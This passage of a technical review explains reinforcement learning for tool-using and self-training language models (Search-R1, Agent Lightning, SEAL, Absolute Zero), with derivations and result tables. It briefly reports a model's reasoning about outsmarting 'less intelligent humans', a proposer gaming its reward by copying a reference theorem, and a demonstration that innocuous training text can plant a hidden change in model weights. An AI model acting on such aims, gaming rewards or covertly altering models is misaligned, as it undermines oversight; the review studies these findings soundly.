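| ASDiv, arithmetic problems | 9.6% | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| MAWPS, arithmetic problems | 9.3% | 15.0% | 44.0% | 19.8% |
| T-REx, missing facts | 33.2% | 34.9% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Natural Questions | 12.2% | 12.6% | 17.7% | 22.6% |

The trained model called tools less readily than these scores suggest. In the tests, the software started a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. When the marker had to be the most likely token, the model called a tool for only 40% of the T-REx statements instead of 98%, and it scored 47.8%. Under the same rule, it called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions in another set, WebQuestions. The model seems to have learned how to call a tool better than it learned when to call one.

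Toolformer also can't use one tool's output as the input for another, or rephrase a search that found nothing useful. The filter evaluated each call separately, so the training data contain no chains of calls.

### Search-R1: a reward for the final answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO to train a model on questions with known answers. The model can search while it works on a question, for up to four turns, and each search returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for searching or for correct formatting.

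One question asked where Teide National Park and Garajonay National Park are located. The trained model went through these steps:

1. It wrote that it needed both locations and searched for the two parks together.
2. The search engine returned a passage about Garajonay, which is on La Gomera, one of the Canary Islands.
3. The model noted that Teide was still missing and searched for it.
4. The search engine returned a passage that places Teide on Tenerife, also in the Canary Islands.
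5. The model answered "Canary Islands, Spain", which matched the reference and earned a reward of 1.

The second query makes sense only in view of the first result. No demonstration taught the model to write it.

Exact matching can be too strict. Another question asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album. The model found a passage saying that the album is self-titled and often called "The Blue Album", and it answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the reward was 0. Jin and colleagues list this as a failure of the model, but the answer was arguably right.

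### Why training leaves out the retrieved text

The transcript in this example contains three pieces by the model, $a_1, a_2, a_3$, and two sets of passages from the search engine, $o_1, o_2$. Let $h_k$ be everything in the transcript before $a_k$. The probability of the whole trajectory is a product in which the two authors take turns:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid h_1)\, P(o_1 \mid h_1, a_1)\, \pi_\theta(a_2 \mid h_2)\, P(o_2 \mid h_2, a_2)\, \pi_\theta(a_3 \mid h_3).$$

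The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which splits into model terms and environment terms:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k) + \sum_{k=1}^{2} \log P(o_k \mid h_k, a_k).$$

The search engine's probabilities $P$ do not depend on the model's weights, so the environment terms have zero gradient, like a user's replies in a conversation. This leaves

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(\tau) \sum_{k=1}^{3} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k) \Big].$$

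The passages still influence training because $h_2$ and $h_3$ contain them, but the model is never trained to predict them. They also add no term of their own to the KL penalty, because $P$ cancels in the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities.

A training program has to enforce this, because it runs the whole transcript through the model, which assigns a probability to every token, including the retrieved ones. Jin and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each retrieved token by 0. Without this mask, the update would contain extra terms $r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)$, where $\pi_\theta(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)$ is the probability the model assigns to the text the search engine returns.

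These extra terms cause problems when the trainer subtracts a baseline. A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged only for text that the model samples itself, and the passages come from the search engine. Training would make passages from successful attempts more predictable and passages from failed attempts less predictable, although both are equally faithful copies of Wikipedia. The extra terms can also outnumber the terms for the model's own tokens. If two searches return 400 tokens each and the model writes 150 in total, 84% of the tokens come from the search engine.

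Jin and colleagues tested the trained models on seven sets of questions, two of which had supplied the training questions:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 13.4% | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| One search, no training | 27.0% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| Search-R1 | 30.3% | 43.1% | 47.9% |
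| Search-R1 without the mask | 26.2% | 34.3% | – |

The fairest baseline for Search-R1 is reinforcement learning without search, since part of any gain may come from learning to phrase answers in the format the grader accepts. For the 7B model, adding search raises the score by 15.5 points over this baseline.

Removing the mask lowers the 7B model's average score by 8.8 points, and the model does worse on all seven sets. Jin and colleagues call the mask's advantage consistent, but the 3B model did slightly better without it on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The questions in these two sets need several steps of reasoning, and the 3B model got only 5% to 10% of them right either way. Even without the mask, the 7B model beat an untrained model given a single search, so the extra terms interfere with learning but don't prevent it.

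The number of searches grew during training. In one example, the model had found Britney Spears's birthplace after two searches and then ran a third on the town. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, but it may also just reflect the lack of a penalty for searching.

### Learning to imitate the tool

The same split applies to SFT on transcripts of tool use. If the loss covers every token, the gradient for one transcript is

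$$\sum_k \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k) + \sum_k \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_k \mid h_k, a_k).$$

The model terms train the model to write calls like those in the data. The terms for $o_k$ train it to predict the tool's output, so it becomes a simulator of its environment as well as a policy.

Toolformer was trained in this way. With its tools switched off, it scored more than 5 points higher on the two sets of arithmetic problems than GPT-J did after SFT on plain web text. Schick and colleagues suspect that the many calls and results in the training data improved the model's own arithmetic. The choice of texts may also have contributed, since the researchers considered a text for calculator calls only if it contained at least three numbers, and dropped texts in which no call passed the filter.

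How useful it is to train on a tool's output depends on the tool. A calculator computes a fixed function, which a model can partly learn. From a search engine, the model can mostly memorise passages, and from a calendar it learns dates that are no longer current. Toolformer's software interrupts the model as soon as it finishes a request, so the model's guess at the result never reaches the transcript. If the software failed to interrupt, a model trained on tool output would probably continue with an invented result in the same format as a real one. A developer who only wants the model to make good calls should mask the tool output in SFT too.

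### When the transcript is not the whole state

In most of the earlier cases, the transcript was a complete state, and each token led to exactly one next state. Tools can change this to different degrees.

An MDP can still describe the problem when the context includes text the language model didn't write. In Search-R1, the transition after a query appends three passages instead of one token. The search engine uses a frozen copy of Wikipedia, so the same query should return the same passages, and the transitions should remain deterministic. If results can vary, as with a live search engine or a human customer, the transitions become random, but the problem can still be an MDP.

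A POMDP is needed when the agent cannot see the full state. Suppose an agent edits a file and sees only a message that the edit succeeded. It doesn't know whether a backup exists or whether another program is about to overwrite the file. Two file systems can therefore produce identical transcripts, yet the agent's next command may work in one and fail in the other. Similarly, an agent using a website sees the underlying database only one page at a time.

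If we treat the entire history of actions and observations as the state, the problem is an MDP again, because the history and the next action determine the probability of each observation. For a language model, this works as long as the whole history stays in its input.

The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* contrasts agents with preference training on each element of the decision problem:

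| | Preference training | Training an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One response | Many steps |
| Actions | Text | Text, and structured calls that query or change the environment |
| Transition | The episode ends, with certainty | Random |
| Reward | One score | A score for the task, and possibly scores for steps |
| Goal | Expected score | Expected discounted return |

Search-R1 fits neither column exactly, since it takes several steps but has a single final score and no discounting. The survey's distinction between text and structured calls is also imprecise, because it assumes that plain text does not alter the environment. A clarifying question, as in the temperature example, changes what the user does next.

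### Agent Lightning: one model call as one action

Many agents are ordinary programs that call a language model at several points, each time with a different prompt. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program as a POMDP. The state is a snapshot of the program's variables, the observation is the input to one model call, and the action is the model's entire output for that call. Between actions, the program can run tools, rearrange text or do anything else.

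A program that answers questions from documents might call the model twice. In the first call, the model sees the question and writes a query. In the second, it sees the question and the retrieved passages and writes the answer. Agent Lightning stores each call as a training example with an input, an output and a reward, and sets both rewards to the final return. A standard single-response algorithm such as GRPO can then train on these examples.

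Separate examples need no mask, because tool output occurs only in their inputs. If each input contains the full transcript so far, the result is the same sum of model terms as in Search-R1, apart from how the program averages over tokens. The advantage is that an input can also be a summary or a filled-in template, which a single long transcript can't represent. Luo and colleagues also object that masking disturbs token positions, but a mask on the loss doesn't, because it leaves every token in the input.

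They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on database queries, document search and arithmetic with a calculator. Rewards rose on all three tasks, but the paper reports only reward curves and doesn't compare the method with others.

In the database agent, the same model writes a query, checks it and rewrites it, but Luo and colleagues train only the writing and the rewriting. If the checker runs on the updated weights, its outputs depend on $\theta$, so an update that treats them as environment terms with zero gradient leaves out part of the true gradient.

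| | Toolformer | Search-R1 | Agent Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The web text before the call | The question and the transcript so far | The program's variables, which the model sees only in part |
| Action | A tool call | A token | The whole output of one model call |
| Transition | Insert the result; the web text continues as written | Append the token; after a query, also the passages | The program runs until its next model call |
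| Source of the reward | The fall in a frozen model's loss | A match with the known answer | Mainly the correctness of the final answer |
| Source of the data | GPT-J with examples in its prompt | Recent samples from the model | Recent runs of the program |
| Main assumptions | A call that makes text predictable is useful | The transcript fits in the context window | Every call can share the final return; untrained parts do not depend on the weights |

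All three claims hold for Search-R1, with the usual approximations of PPO. They also hold for Agent Lightning, except when a model call whose output is not trained on uses the weights being trained.

### Which results survive random transitions

The policy gradient still holds when the model uses tools, as the derivation of the mask shows. So does Davis and Recht's result that training with right-or-wrong rewards raises some function $h(p)$ of the success rate $p$, although $p$ now also depends on randomness in the environment.

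The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty does not carry over to whole trajectories when tool results are random. Suppose the reference model chooses equally often between a safe tool, which always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one, which gives a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 0.1$, weighting each trajectory by $e^{R/\beta}$ gives the risky tool 85% of the total weight, although its average reward is only 0.1. This weighting makes lucky results more likely, but a policy can change only how often each tool is chosen. The optimal policy uses each tool's expected reward in the exponent and picks the risky tool 0.7% of the time.

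DRIFT could use weights of this kind safely because a verifier with a fixed message adds no randomness. On a live website, these weights would favour gambles. Filtered fine-tuning has a milder form of the problem, since it also keeps attempts that succeeded by luck. When outcomes depend partly on chance, ReST-EM's lower bound still holds, but a perfect round of training no longer produces a model that always succeeds.

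The implicit reward behind DPO fails as well. With deterministic transitions, adding up $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over a response gives its total reward, minus a constant for the prompt. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that random transitions leave value terms that do not cancel. After some regrouping, their result is

$$\sum_t r_t = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

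The last sum measures luck, or how much better the environment's replies were than the agent could expect. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, which cancels $V^*(s_0)$ but not this sum.

Oh and colleagues replace the reward with the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state. Let $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$, which averages over the possible next states $s'$. (Unlike $Q^*$ in the account of DPO, it leaves out the reference term.) For each state, the best policy is

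$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s),$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

This holds for random transitions because $Q$ already averages over them. Suppose the reference model searches or guesses with equal probability. Guessing earns a reward of 0, and searching earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. At $\beta = 1$, the value of the starting state is 0.28, the best policy searches 62% of the time, and the log-ratio for searching is 0.22. This log-ratio scores the decision to search, so it is the same whether or not the search finds anything.

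Oh and colleagues call this log-ratio the progress advantage and use it to score agents without training a reward model, so they need only a released model and an earlier version of it. They tested it by using it to pick one of eight attempts at a task. Compared with a random pick, this raised the average success rate over four benchmarks from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. These figures are optimistic, because Oh and colleagues chose the best of 25 ways of combining the token scores for each setting. When they used the same way for every setting, the method still ranked first of eight methods.

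The theory has the same weakness as DPO's implicit reward. The identity holds for any two models with the same possible outputs, however they were trained, so it can't guarantee that the reward measures success at the task. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that one can hardly check whether a released model is close to the optimum of its training objective.

They also ran a controlled test on two puzzle games. They trained the model themselves, so they knew the true reference. In Sokoban, where a given move always has the same result, choosing by score found a successful attempt out of 128 for every starting position. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, choosing by score beat a random pick but did far worse than a perfect choice, as one would expect from a score that doesn't account for luck.

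### Credit across turns

SCoRe credited each answer only with its own immediate reward. This rule would be useless for a search agent, because the reward comes only with the final answer. Agent Lightning and Search-R1 with GRPO instead credit every turn with the final result. Like GRPO's equal credit for tokens, this is correct on average but noisy, and randomness in the environment adds to the noise.

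Suppose an agent has a 35% chance of success before it sends a query. Half the time, the query returns a useful passage and the chance rises to 80%. Otherwise it falls to 20%. The average chance after the query is 50%, so the query should get a credit of +0.15. With the final reward and a baseline of 0.35, the query gets +0.65 after a success and −0.35 after a failure. A value function that estimates the chance of success from the transcript once the passages arrive would give +0.45 or −0.15. Both methods average +0.15, but the value function lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.09.

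Experiments don't yet show a clear benefit from learned values. When Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model, PPO, which has a value function, scored 43.1%, while GRPO, which doesn't, scored 35.0%. But PPO scored about 1 point lower than GRPO with the 7B instruction-tuned model and both 3B models. Some of PPO's advantage with the 7B base model may come from stability, since GRPO's reward collapsed in long runs. REINFORCE with a single attempt per question, which also has no value function, scored 41.0% with that model, close to PPO's score.

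No way of sharing credit helps if every attempt fails, which is common when a task takes many steps and only the final result counts. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short strategy before each action. They sample the strategy at a higher temperature than the action, because random variation in actions is often trivial. An agent operating a phone, for instance, may just tap different points on the same button. During training, the model also sometimes reads a failed strategy, along with any error messages, and has to propose a better one.

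On multi-step programming tasks, the trained model solved 73% of the training problems on the first attempt. The best other reinforcement learning method reached 64%, and the original model solved only 69% even with 2,048 attempts per problem. This is evidence that training can achieve more than repeated sampling from the original model. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the original model wasn't given error messages from its earlier failures.

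### When the context is cut or summarised

On long tasks, the transcript outgrows the context window. Dropping old messages can break the Markov property, and so can replacing them with a summary. Suppose a summary includes the fact that an invoice is ready but not whether the agent has already paid it. The agent should pay only if it hasn't already, and the model can't tell from the summary whether it has.

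REINFORCE still works because its derivation doesn't use the Markov property, so it gives the gradient for a policy that acts on whatever input it gets. If the model writes the summary itself, the summary is an action, and its tokens belong in the loss. Value functions are harder to use, because the value of paying the invoice depends on how often the agent reaches this summary with the invoice unpaid, and that frequency changes as the policy changes.

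A good summary can still work better than a long history. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to choose the next subtask, take the individual steps, and keep a short progress note that it rewrites after each step. When choosing a step, the model sees only the subtask, the note and the latest observation. Training starts with SFT on expert demonstrations, to which DeepSeek's model added subtasks and notes. A value network then scores stored steps, and the model trains on them by SFT, weighting each step by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the step's estimated advantage.

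With Mistral-7B, this method solved 130 of the 134 unseen household tasks in ALFWorld (97.0%), while the next best method solved 76.9%. On unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it scored 75.2, compared with 65.1 for the next best. Reinforcement learning explains only part of this lead, because SFT on the annotated demonstrations had already outperformed the earlier methods.

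## SEAL: training a model to write its own training data

DeepSeek's model wrote part of the training data for that household agent. Developers call such machine-written text synthetic data, and they produce it in three ways. In distillation, a stronger model with fixed weights writes the text and a weaker one learns to reproduce it. In filtered fine-tuning, the model being trained writes the text and a check removes the failures. Developers can also train a model to write better training data by rewarding it for texts from which a model learns a lot.

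Distillation is SFT on examples written by a stronger model instead of by people, so it is not reinforcement learning by itself. A developer who keeps only the stronger model's correct answers is using a reward, but nobody scores the weaker model's own attempts.

### Self-edits

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, train the writing. Their method, SEAL, comes from MIT. In its main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B has to absorb passages from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, so that it can later answer the questions without seeing the passage. One round goes as follows:

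1. The model reads each of 50 passages and writes five lists of implications for each. Such a list is called a self-edit.
2. For every self-edit, software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list, then asks the copy the questions. It does this three times and averages the accuracy.
3. The trainer keeps the best self-edit for each passage and discards all the copies.
4. SFT trains the original model to write the 50 winning self-edits when it reads their passages.

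The fine-tuning in step 2 is the inner loop, where a copy of the model learns the content of a passage. In the outer loop, the model learns how to write study material. A self-edit can also set the learning rate and other training details for the inner loop.

### An action that changes the weights

In the earlier cases, an action added text to a context. Here the action is a whole self-edit $e$, and the transition is a change of the weights:

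$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, e), \qquad r(e, \theta) = \text{accuracy of } \pi_{\theta'} \text{ on the questions}.$$

The state consists of the passage $C$ and the weights $\theta$, although the model receives only the passage as input. Zweiger and colleagues include the weights because the same self-edit can help one version of the model and be useless to another that has already learned the facts. This makes samples from earlier versions harder to reuse than in most reinforcement learning. Importance weights can correct for the change in a self-edit's probability but not for the change in its reward, which would have to be measured again. SEAL therefore draws and tests new self-edits in each round.

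During training, the trainer tests the new weights $\theta'$ and then discards them, so each episode has one step. Within a round, SEAL is therefore a contextual bandit whose reward takes a lot of compute to calculate. When someone uses the method to keep a model up to date, however, the changes stay, so each update affects the model that is trained on the next passage.

### What SEAL leaves out

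Since the reward depends on the weights, the gradient of the expected reward has an extra term, the average of $\nabla_\theta\, r(e,\theta)$, as it does for a model that grades itself. The usual policy gradient makes good self-edits more likely. The extra term would change the weights so that the model learns more from the same self-edit. SEAL drops this term by treating the reward as a fixed number. In self-grading, the term encourages lenient grades, but it could be useful here because people wrote the questions and answers.

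Computing it means differentiating through the inner training. If that training were a single gradient step, $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta; e)$, and $R(\theta')$ were the probability of the correct answers, the chain rule would give

$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \big(I - \eta \nabla^2 \ell(\theta; e)\big)\, \nabla R(\theta').$$

The matrix $\nabla^2 \ell$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and each further step adds another such factor. Zweiger and colleagues justify dropping the term on the grounds that the reward isn't differentiable. That is true of a grader's verdict, but the probability of a reference answer is differentiable, so the main obstacle is probably the amount of computation required.

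SEAL also simplifies the outer loop. PPO and GRPO proved unstable, so it uses filtered fine-tuning, as in ReST-EM. A self-edit that scores 1 point above the others therefore counts as much as one that scores 30 points above them, and SEAL selects one for each passage even if all five did harm. With about five questions per passage and three copies, the selection depends on roughly 15 answers and is partly due to chance.

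A fuller treatment would restore the missing term, give credit to the individual sentences of a self-edit, and count its effect on later passages. *Self-Adapting Language Models* does none of these, but some later work does. *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026) sends gradients of the target score back through the inner updates. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, solve the credit problem. They give each synthetic text $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ in the inner training loss, leave all the weights at 1, and use as its reward

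$$r(x_i) = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\Phi$ is the trained model's score. The reward measures how much the score would rise if the text counted slightly more. With one plain gradient step, a text earns a positive reward if it pushes the weights in roughly the direction that would raise the score. The writer and the learner are separate models, so no term goes missing.

Thrush and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a policy gradient with these rewards approximates the gradient for the whole dataset. The proof covers plain gradient descent in the inner loop, but their experiments worked only with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser. In one demonstration, a model learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that ordinary training on the paraphrases produced a QR code in the weights of GPT-2's last layer. This also shows a risk, since training on innocuous text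 can make a precise, hidden change to a model.

### Learning passages and solving puzzles

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on 200 new passages with 974 questions, training either on one passage at a time or on all of them together:

| Accuracy without the passage | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
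| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The implications written by GPT-4.1 are the distillation baseline. SEAL's lead over them in the first column is too small to mean much with 974 questions, but matching them at all is impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model. The outer loop's benefit, which is the difference between the third and last rows, is 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 for 200 passages together, a setting in which training never tested the self-edits.

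The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the reinforcement learning:

| Instruction to the model | Before | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Turn it into questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

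Changing the prompt to ask for a "long" list raised the score more than two rounds of training with the original prompt did. But two rounds of training raised the score by 2.5 to 11.4 points with every prompt, so the outer loop does more than make the lists longer. GPT-4.1 was given only the original prompt and might also have done better with another.

The second experiment used ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which a few examples define a rule. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose how to augment the examples and which training settings to use. Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. Its self-edits succeeded 20% of the time before SEAL training and 72.5% after it, while a configuration designed by people succeeded 100% of the time. The test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the human-designed configuration could solve.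 Because one configuration could solve every puzzle, the result doesn't show that the model adapts its training to each puzzle.

Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate. A round on SQuAD needs 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two H100 processors. These runs yield 50 examples, enough for ten updates of the model's weights.

When the model kept its changes and learned one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The reward does not penalize this decline because it measures only performance on the current passage. Like SCoRe, SEAL credits an action only with its immediate reward, but in SEAL the consequences this ignores are harmful.

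*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) ran the loop on Qwen3-8B and left the original passage out of the inner training data. Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4% with the implications prompt but fell from 50.3% to 40.7% with the rewriting prompt. Accuracy with the rewriting prompt also fell on the training passages, which should not happen if the updates follow the gradient of expected accuracy. The rewrites had become shorter, so they may have lost facts. Cheong and colleagues also changed the grader and kept two self-edits per passage instead of one, so the missing passage may not be the only cause.

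The model then wrote its own instructions and chose its own learning rate, using a record of the best and worst earlier attempts. Accuracy started at 4.4%, because the chosen learning rate severely damaged the model, then rose to 45.1% after two rounds and fell to 36.5% after four. By the fourth round, the five instructions the model proposed were nearly identical.

### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

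SEAL still needs people to supply questions. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply whichever one is missing. In the simplest kind, the proposer writes a program and an input, Python computes the output, and the solver predicts it. Software accepts a program only if it runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

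The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If $s$ is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This reward somewhat favours hard tasks, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. The proposer earns 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved four times. If the true success rate is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^n$, since the proposer gets nothing when all attempts fail. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest for a task that the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

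### Why two rewards make a game

On any task that the solver sometimes solves, the solver's average reward $s$ and the proposer's reward $1-s$ add up to 1, so one role gains what the other loses. The kind of task that earns the proposer the most reward therefore depends on the solver's current success rates. Suppose the solver gets 90% of string tasks and 30% of arithmetic tasks right because it has mostly practised strings. The proposer then earns more by setting arithmetic tasks. After the solver practises arithmetic, its two success rates may swap, and the proposer would then earn more by setting string tasks again.

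A single MDP can't describe this, because it has one reward and fixed rules for what follows each action. For the solver, the proposer is part of the environment, and that environment changes as the proposer learns. The proposer's reward for the same task falls as the solver improves. The standard model for this is a Markov game, in which each player has its own reward. The goal is then an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its policy alone, rather than a single best policy. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) models a similar loop as a minimax game, in which a challenger minimises the reward that a solver maximises. *Absolute Zero* differs because neither role earns a reward on an impossible task.

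Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write a single objective for the shared weights, the expected value of $r_{\text{propose}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{solve}}$. Taken literally, it would be a poor goal. At $\lambda = 1$ the expected total for a task is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n + p = 1 - (1-p)^n,$$

the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds. With eight attempts this is already 0.996 for a solver that is right half the time, which leaves almost no reason to improve further. Training works because the algorithm credits each role's text with that role's reward only, and treats the success rate in the proposer's reward as a fixed number. This is the same simplification as in SEAL, but here it is essential, since the omitted term would train the solver to fail.

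### Does the proposer need training?

The results for two 7-billion-parameter models were:

| Average score | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero, training the solver only | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on 57,000 curated problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
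| Absolute Zero from the Coder model | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The gains in mathematics are striking because the model practised only on code. The paper's main claim is that Absolute Zero beats models trained on human-curated problems, but this holds only for the version that starts from the Coder model. Absolute Zero finished 1.8 points behind the model trained on 57,000 problems when both started from the same base. A version based on Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points. In one chain of reasoning, that version wrote about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues cite as a reason for oversight.

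Training the proposer added only 1.4 points. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with the Coder model and found a similarly small effect. Training the solver alone raised coding from 46.6% to 55.0% and mathematics from 40.5% to 48.0%. The full method reached 56.9% and 47.7%, averaged over three runs. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on checkable tasks, however they are chosen. Training the proposer may matter more in longer runs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that in theorem proving, a solver with a frozen task-writer soon ran out of things to learn.

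Difficulty is also a crude measure of what a task teaches. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) rewards the proposer for a student's measured improvement on hard problems, which applies SEAL's reward to setting problems. *CompassPlay* estimates this improvement with less compute by checking whether a task's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. Its scores were 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.7 points higher in mathematics than with the difficulty reward, although the mathematics gain was about as large as the variation between runs. It used 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps, whereas a re-implementation of the direct measurement used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps.

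The proposer can exploit the new reward too. In theorem proving, its prompt included the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and by the 75th iteration, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near copies of that theorem. *CompassPlay* suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty.

The check on tasks may matter more than any of these rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the rewards and the check separately while training a model to predict the output of Python programs. The model started at about 14% accuracy. With the check, it reached 67% to 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. Without the check, every version fell below 1%. Solvers rewarded for true answers failed because the pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous, while solvers rewarded for agreement learned to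 give the same answer every time. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is sufficient without the check. In a simpler language that can't produce ambiguous output, however, solvers rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting level without the check, while those rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

| | Distillation | SEAL | Absolute Zero, proposing | Absolute Zero, solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
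| State | The prompt and the stronger model's text so far | The passage and the weights; the model sees only the passage | Past tasks and the solver's weights; the model sees only the tasks | The task |
| Action | The next token | A self-edit | A task | An answer |
| Transition | Append the written token | Fine-tune a copy of the model | Python checks the task and the solver attempts it | None |
| Source of the reward | None | The copy's accuracy on human-written questions | The solver's failure rate, or 0 if it always fails | Python |
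| Source of the data | A stronger model | Self-edits from the current model | Recent samples from the model | Recent samples from the model |
| Main assumptions | The text is worth copying | Every passage comes with questions; side effects on other knowledge don't matter | Hard but solvable tasks teach the most | Accepted tasks have checkable answers |

The representation claim holds for SEAL if the state includes the weights, and for Absolute Zero if the setup is treated as a game. The objective claim holds for SEAL for one round at most, while the model that learns from the self-edits stays fixed. Even then, choosing the best of five self-edits only approximates the objective. The update claim fails for SEAL, as it does for ReST-EM. In Absolute Zero, the solver's reward is fixed for a given set of tasks, but the proposer's is fixed only for a given solver. Both roles learn by a form of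 REINFORCE, so the update claim holds approximately for each.

### Self-generated data before reinforcement learning

A model can also write its own data to prepare for reinforcement learning. Agents trained with *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a self-play method, benefited from practising on tasks they had made themselves before reinforcement learning on human-written ones. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, measured the benefit of a simpler preparation, fine-tuning on a filtered set of varied solutions.

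They had Llama 3.2 3B solve about 7,100 grade-school problems in up to 64 ways each, following the mathematician George Pólya's advice on problem solving, such as working backward from the goal. For each problem and approach, the model wrote 128 solutions. A program removed the wrong ones, and a separate reward model picked the one that best followed the approach. After SFT on these solutions, the model went through GRPO. The table shows how often it solved a problem at least once in 64 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

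| Preparation | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| One round of STaR | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 16 approaches per problem | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 approaches per problem | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Preparation with 16 approaches raised the score after GRPO by 3.9 points. About half of this gain came from avoiding the loss of rarer solutions that GRPO caused on its own. The reported errors measure variation across repeated samples from one trained model, not across repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

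Variety mattered more than the number of problems. With 7,408 examples in both cases, 16 approaches to each of 463 problems gave a relative improvement of about 7% over one solution to each of 7,408 problems. Correctness also mattered, since on all six benchmarks the model did worse after preparation on varied solutions with wrong answers than with no preparation. Hou and colleagues had found wrong answers useful in SFT, but they mixed them with right ones.

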